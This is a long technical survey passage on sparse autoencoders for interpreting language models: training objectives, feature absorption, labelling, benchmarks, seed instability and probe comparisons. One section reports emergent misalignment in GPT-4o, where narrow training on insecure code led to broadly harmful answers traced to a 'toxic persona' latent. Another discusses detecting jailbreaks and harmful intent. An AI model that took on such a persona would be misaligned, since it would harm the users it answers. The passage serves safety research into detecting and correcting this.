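The proposal explains why vector arithmetic works on sequences. Changing the second item from 1 to 5 adds the same vector whatever the other items are, so (2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) should give (2, 5, 7). Zhang and McCoy found that such analogies picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time in small recurrent networks. When they replaced those networks' activations with ones built from fillers and roles, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

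The fit was worse in large language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", fillers and roles explained more than 60% of the variation in the activation at the full stop, compared with more than 90% in models built to represent whole texts as vectors. All the sentences had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand, so this account has not been tested on ordinary text.

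Binding fillers to roles is also compatible with linearity, since each filler-role pair still adds a fixed vector. The new claim is that these vectors are related. If 77 occupations can each be subject or object, a model with unrelated vectors needs 154 of them, but a model with related vectors can build all 154 from its representations of the 77 occupations and the two roles.

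## How sparse autoencoders are trained and what they have produced

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for representation vectors without labels, usually on the assumption that each feature has a single fixed vector. The rule that keeps each decomposition sparse largely determines whether the SAE finds the language model's own features.

### Encoding and reconstructing an activation

Training an SAE doesn't change the language model. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE to turn each activation h into a close copy, ĥ:

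p = W_enc h + b_enc

z = p, with most of its numbers set to zero

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, takes the dot product of h with each latent's encoder vector and adds a constant. A sparsity rule then sets most of the results to zero, giving z, the latents' activation values. The decoder multiplies each latent's dictionary direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation value and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

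An SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, has about 65,000 latents for each layer of Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. At most 50 or 100 of these latents are active on any token, depending on the version.

In the toy model, a good SAE would encode with the probe vectors of "cat" and "happy", (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and decode with their representation vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For the text about a moderately happy cat, the latents would be 1 and 0.5, and the decoder would rebuild the activation (1.3, 0.4) exactly.

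### Sparsity rules

The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activation values:

z = ReLU(p)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer latents but reconstruct its input less accurately. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the dictionary directions must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activation values smaller.

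The L1 penalty also makes activation values too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose an activation is a times a single dictionary direction, and the latent for that direction has value z. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a latent that should be 1 is 0.9, and one that should be 0.5 is 0.4.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by fixing the number of active latents:

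z = TopK(p)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

TopK keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose the sparsity directly. But every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complex its activation is.

TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations. For example, suppose k = 2 and the encoder gives the values 5, 3 and 2 for one activation and 4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps two values from each, including the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first activation gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so the result for one text doesn't depend on the others. In one SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained this way, the number of active latents ranged from one to more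 than 80.

The third main type, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on the number of active latents, known as L0:

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

An active latent adds the same penalty whether its value is 1 or 10, so the penalty does not cause shrinkage. However, the number of active latents changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient for the thresholds. Researchers may also have to try several values of λ to get the sparsity they want.

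Large SAEs can also lose much of their dictionary to dead latents, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to point in the same direction, and by adding a small loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones fail to reconstruct.

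### Why the sparsest dictionary can be wrong

Researchers want a dictionary that matches the model's features, and sparsity is only a proxy for that. In the toy model, the sparsest dictionary can differ from the one that matches the features. Separate latents for "cat" and "happy" reconstruct the activation (1.3, 0.4) with values of 1 and 0.5, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.5, leaving out the factor λ. A single "happy cat" latent with the direction (0.96, 0.29) reconstructs the same activation with a value of √(1.3² + 0.4²), or about 1.36. The merged latent therefore has a lower penalty, even though the model encodes two separate features. TopK and JumpReLU also favour the merged latent, because it replaces two active latents with one.

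A merged latent takes up a place in the dictionary, and it reconstructs the activation exactly only when the two features occur in the same proportion. If the cat is fully happy, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), and the "happy cat" latent alone leaves a squared error of about 0.09. Merging is therefore most worthwhile when a combination is common and the dictionary has room to spare. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and give the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle".

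Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could have a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal nothing about the model's features.

Larger dictionaries also cause feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one. For example, a "punctuation" latent may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent's direction can include the "punctuation" direction, so one active latent represents both punctuation in general and the specific mark. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and understand.

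They were more concerned about a related failure, which they called feature absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short". The activation is then (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other words starting with "S". The table compares two dictionaries, each with two latents, that reconstruct both activations perfectly.

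| | Dictionary that matches the features | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "sand" | A | A |
| Active on "short" | A and B | B only |
| L1 penalty for "short", without λ | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption makes the dictionary sparser and, unlike the "happy cat" latent, doesn't take up an extra place in it. But latent A now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy, and demonstrated absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

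They then found the same thing in Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "S", but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was much less similar to a probe for "starts with S", but its activation value was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter much more than deleting any other. After they removed the "S" direction from the latent, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

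Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for safety uses because a latent that seems to track deception could miss some kinds of deception without any sign that it does.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to prevent this. Bussmann and colleagues made the SAE reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536:

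loss = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², summed over the dictionary sizes m

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss also includes the term for dead latents.)

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary has only latent A. If A is inactive on "short", this dictionary returns (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 2. If A is active with a value of 1, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way, so the total error is lower if A stays active. The early latents therefore tend to learn broad features, and the later ones add detail.

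In tests on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka training lowered the absorption rate to 0.05, from 0.49 with ordinary BatchTopK. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs may still find different latents.

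### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE provides numbered directions without names. To label a latent, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), for example, the top texts for one latent include a parent writing that nobody is perfect and a programmer writing that every system has "warts". The researchers labelled it as about flaws, especially human ones.

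Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a typical method:

1. A language model sees some texts on which the latent is active and some on which it isn't, and writes a short explanation of the difference.
2. The model then gets the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
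3. The score depends on how often the predictions are right.

A latent's label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier method gave the label "stop" a high score, although the latent was inactive on most other uses of the word. Random texts rarely contain "stop", so testing the label on them would seldom expose the error. The problem gets worse as latents become more specific.

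Absorption is easy to miss because a label such as "starts with S" fits all the top examples, and a random test is unlikely to include the few words on which the latent should be active but isn't. The top examples can also make a latent seem more specific than it is. OpenAI found that many latents were also active on texts unrelated to their apparent meaning.

Scores also vary between runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the labels of one SAE five times and estimated that a difference of less than 0.016 between two SAEs could be noise. These methods also label a latent only by the texts that activate it, not by its effect on the model's output, which researchers can test by steering.

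### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Two groups showed in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable directions in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, studied small Pythia models. Automated labels for the SAE latents scored better than labels for directions from several older methods.

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Many of the latents were much more specific, such as one that responded to Arabic script and another that responded to DNA sequences.

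In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They found latents for people and places as well as for abstract properties, including one for what Shu and colleagues call "sycophantic praise". Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were ever active.

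One latent was active when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. To test its effect, the researchers fixed its value at a chosen level c while the model was running:

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Here zᵢ is the latent's normal value and dᵢ is its dictionary direction. When Anthropic's researchers set c to ten times the highest value they had observed, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with this latent turned up. That version kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

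The demonstration made SAEs widely known. It showed that a direction found without labels can have a specific and recognisable effect on the output. But the value was far outside the normal range, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how the model uses the direction in ordinary text.

A month later, Gao and colleagues published SAEs for GPT-4. The largest had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. They also trained many smaller ones to find out how the error depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k. Their fitted formula is:

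error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.35 for 1.6 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n, so about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that an SAE can't capture with a few directions.

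Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. This is a common measure, but setting the activations to zero is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore also compared the result with models trained with less computing power, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstructions performed like a model trained with only 10% as much. OpenAI concluded that a full map of such a model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents.

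### Open releases

Most researchers can't afford to train SAEs on every layer of a large model, so public collections have become important. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs in its main set. In December 2025 it released a larger collection for its Gemma 3 models, which involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Qwen-Scope*, released in 2026, contains 544 SAEs, counting each layer and version separately.

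| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of 27B | Five Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Where in each layer | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
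| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | TopK |

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can use them to trace circuits. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for latents that are active too often, which eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. This matters for labelling because they found rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret. They also say researchers still disagree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

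The Qwen team used sparse autoencoder latents to diagnose a fault in Qwen3 models, which sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of an answer to an English prompt. When the team ranked the latents by their activation in one such answer, a latent for Chinese text was near the top, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. The team also developed a training method that penalises the activation of such latents so that models switch languages less often.

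### What latents have revealed about behaviour

Latents are more useful when they suggest an explanation that researchers didn't already have than when they show something expected, such as a latent for Chinese being active when a model writes Chinese. The best-known example of a new explanation concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

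In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in GPT-4o. They looked for the latents whose activation had increased most after the harmful training. Several seemed to represent kinds of character, or personas. The most important one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them.

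These results suggest that the training strengthens a persona the model had already learned from its pretraining text, which would explain why a narrow set of examples has such broad effects. The evidence is stronger than for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because the persona latent also became more active without steering. Other directions might still affect the answers similarly, as role vectors did for sycophancy.

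The number of active latents may also be informative. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active over the course of a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active latents rose with the number of typos.

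Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar text. A simpler explanation for the small model is that its SAE had also trained only on clean stories. An SAE may need more latents to reconstruct any activation unlike those in its training data, even if the model isn't representing more concepts. The count could still be useful for flagging unusual inputs, whatever the extra latents mean.

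## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary, and people can usually label many of its latents. That doesn't show that the dictionary matches the model's own features, because nobody knows what those are. Since 2025, researchers have therefore compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks with measurable results, and with deliberately handicapped SAEs that ought to fail. In one such comparison, AxBench, SAE directions steered less well than prompting or difference in means.

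### Probes built from latents

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe on a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the raw activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They ran Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations through Gemma Scope SAEs, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents.

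The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The difference in test AUROC between the two choices measures how much SAE probes add to the baselines.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

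- Scarce data: they used as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- Wrong labels: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Shifted data: for eight tasks, they tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first three settings, and they often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. This can happen when a latent detects something narrower than its label describes. One latent, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it was inactive on the French phrase.

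Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 of their datasets. The probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of the datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%. Much of the advantage had therefore come from a weak baseline.

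A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that using the same layer for every task is unfair to SAEs. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and in a more scattered form at layer 20, where an ordinary probe could still detect it. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, so their results may understate what SAE probes can do.

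### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent, whether or not the model refused them. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Others had extra instructions that made them harmless, such as a request only to count the words in the text. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and instructions.

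A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE latent could separate even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could separate them, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Part of the problem is that SAEs discard relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on held-out data from the same source but by 0.048 on the shifted data. This and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

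Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, each with its own latent. The SAEs may have missed or distorted those concepts. Or the model may have no compact representation of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help.

In the discussion that followed, Marks, a co-author of the earlier study of truth directions, objected more generally that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiment tests a theory about which classifiers generalise, not whether the latents are accurate. Another commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data.

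These replies defend SAEs as descriptions of the model, but someone with labelled examples should still start with an ordinary linear probe.

### What the standard benchmark measures

Researchers mostly compare new kinds of SAE on SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. The table summarises its main tests, as described by Chanin and by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

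| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier detects a known concept from one or a few latents |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can use a latent's label to predict which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others |
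| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much of a classifier's bias disappears after deleting latents linked to the bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over part of a broad feature |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |

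High scores would be good evidence for SAEs if an SAE had to learn the model's features to get them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts held at or near random values. They compared three handicapped designs with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

- A frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, while the encoder learns freely.
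- A frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, while the thresholds and dictionary directions learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder has dictionary directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and they did as well or better on RAVEL. The fully frozen designs were much worse at reconstruction, explaining 58–60% of the variance, and scored about 0.57–0.63 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing, however, an SAE with a frozen decoder matched the trained one at one sparsity level, with both scoring 0.70. An SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65.

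The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because training can move those directions well away from their random starting points. If a direction starts at r and the model has a feature f at right angles to it, training can move the direction to 0.8r + 0.6f. This satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The result therefore shows that a partly learned dictionary is enough for a high score.

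The sparse probing result is a bigger problem for the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can also "interpret" transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still preserve the input text, so an SAE can find patterns in the text itself. A latent with a clear label therefore doesn't show that training taught the model that concept.

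Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

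An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. However, the test packs unusually many features into few dimensions. The formulas that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for a million features suggest that reading 20 out of 3,200 features with dot products takes about 680 dimensions, while the test has 100. SAEs may do better on activations with thousands of dimensions, if the number of features present at once is similar.

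### How reliable the scores are

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's tests in 2026, partly with another artificial dataset of 16,384 known features, some of which occurred only together with others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this dataset and also built a perfect one from the true features.

SCR gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents, SAEs whose dictionaries more closely matched the true features tended to get lower scores (rank correlation −0.64). TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with this match (−0.03). With 500 deletions, both scores also fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

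Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary at least partly covered. But it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five. With one latent, it can detect a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs from single runs, while the older version can only detect differences of at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version, and their headline gap between trained and handicapped SAEs was only 0.03 (0.72 against 0.69), so the near-tie may partly reflect an imprecise test.

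Even with the better tests, it is hard to detect the effects of small design changes. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and could distinguish them with any confidence on only 7 of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best result may be due to the random seed rather than the design.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

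Random seeds also affect which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

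By this measure, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller share of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

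Latents found in many runs tended to have better labels, but some of the unmatched ones were also easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

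More training data helps, but SAEs can do well on measures such as reconstruction long before their latents stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with far less data, and labeling and probing scores didn't rise consistently with more. But the share of latents that matched the reference kept rising, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show.

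| SAE | 5 million (%) | 25 million (%) | 50 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| BatchTopK | 2 | 17 | 29 |

These figures compare different amounts of data, not different seeds, so they don't show whether two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would agree.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Groups of directions cover the same small subspaces from run to run, even though the individual directions change.

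Curved features are one possible reason that two SAEs share few latents. If the days of the week lie on an idealised circle and an SAE can use two latents at a time, three dictionary directions at 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to reconstruct every day exactly. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° work just as well, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other. If one SAE learned the first set and another learned the second, Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of these latents as shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

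Under this explanation, the problem is what the latents mean rather than whether they are stable. None of the three latents stands for a particular day, and the dictionary doesn't mark them as parts of one feature. An SAE that uses only one latent at a time could have a separate latent for each day. Those latents would be easier to label, but they still wouldn't show the days' circular order. To find that order, researchers would have to look at groups of latents, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the circles in GPT-2.

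### The unexplained remainder and new training objectives

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark called this remainder the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. The harmful-intent experiment shows that the remainder can contain useful information, since a probe on the reconstructions did worse on shifted data.

Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and still lose different information. In the toy model, an error of 0.2 along (1, 0) changes only the reading of "cat", by 0.2, while an error of the same size along (0.6, 0.8) changes only the reading of "happy". Ordinary training penalizes both errors equally.

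Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a term to the loss that penalises the effect on linear probes. If the rows of X are n activations and y holds a label for each, the predictions of the best ridge regression probe are K(X)y, where:

K(X) = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The constant λ controls the penalty on large weights. For reconstructions X̂, the distortion is:

‖K(X)y − K(X̂)y‖²

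This compares a probe fitted to the activations with one fitted to the reconstructions. Training uses random labels y, so no one has to specify in advance which properties people will want to read.

In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, the new objective reduced this distortion by 10.6–11.4% with no loss of reconstruction quality. But GPT-2 did worse with the new reconstructions than with the ordinary ones on a test of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In Pythia, the objective didn't improve probes restricted to a few latents. Preserving what a newly trained probe can read evidently doesn't ensure that each concept gets its own latent, or that the model's later layers get what they need.

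Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied a related problem near the end of the network, where the final matrix amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the output scores as an equal error in the second. An SAE trained on those scores therefore concentrates on the amplified direction. Xiao and Wilson undo the amplification before training the SAE.

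On artificial data whose features were sparse before the amplification, removing the amplification raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91. When the features were sparse after the amplification, removing it lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48. The better choice for a real model therefore depends on whether its features are sparse before or after the amplification, which nobody knows. On three language models, the method reconstructed the activations better in all 18 settings tested but reconstructed the output scores worse in 17 of them.

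### Discovering unknown concepts

The main defence of SAEs is that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. A linear probe needs someone to choose a concept and label examples of it, while an SAE can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues take this position in their 2025 paper *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

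In DeepMind's project, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while preparing their data that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had also read the prompts.

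Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. The best latents responded to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could also find this without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly, which was on punctuation. The SAE's remaining advantages are convenience, since public collections already come with labels, and the ability to separate several patterns that a probe would combine into one direction.

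In another dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels. When three language models voted on the labels of 1,000 sentences, they rejected 25%. An ordinary probe could also help find mislabelled sentences, but where the vote contradicted the dataset, the latent was much more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. This is an advantage of learning without labels. The earlier test couldn't show it because its label errors were random, whereas people's mistakes may follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

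Marks sees more value in using sparse autoencoders to correct a model when no labelled data can isolate the problem. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely on gender because all the doctors in its training data are men. A person can read the labels of the latents the classifier uses and delete the latents about gender, without any examples of female doctors. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well here, so the method still needs a harder test.

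SAEs are therefore best suited to exploratory work, such as checking a dataset for unintended patterns, finding labels that may be wrong, and suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour. The dictionary can be incomplete and change from run to run and still be useful, as long as researchers test each suggestion by other means, such as new labelled examples or an intervention. Training several SAEs with different seeds should produce more suggestions to test. An audit that has to rule out a dangerous concept can't rely on an SAE, because the concept may be missing from the dictionary even if the model represents it.

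## Reading activations as words with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Lens methods turn an activation from any layer into a ranked list of tokens, using the unembedding matrix that normally scores candidates for the next token. The model's vocabulary therefore supplies the labels, whereas someone still has to label the numbered directions that a sparse autoencoder produces.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

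The simplest version is the logit lens, named after logits, the usual term for the unembedding's scores. It applies the model's last step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling applied just before it. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

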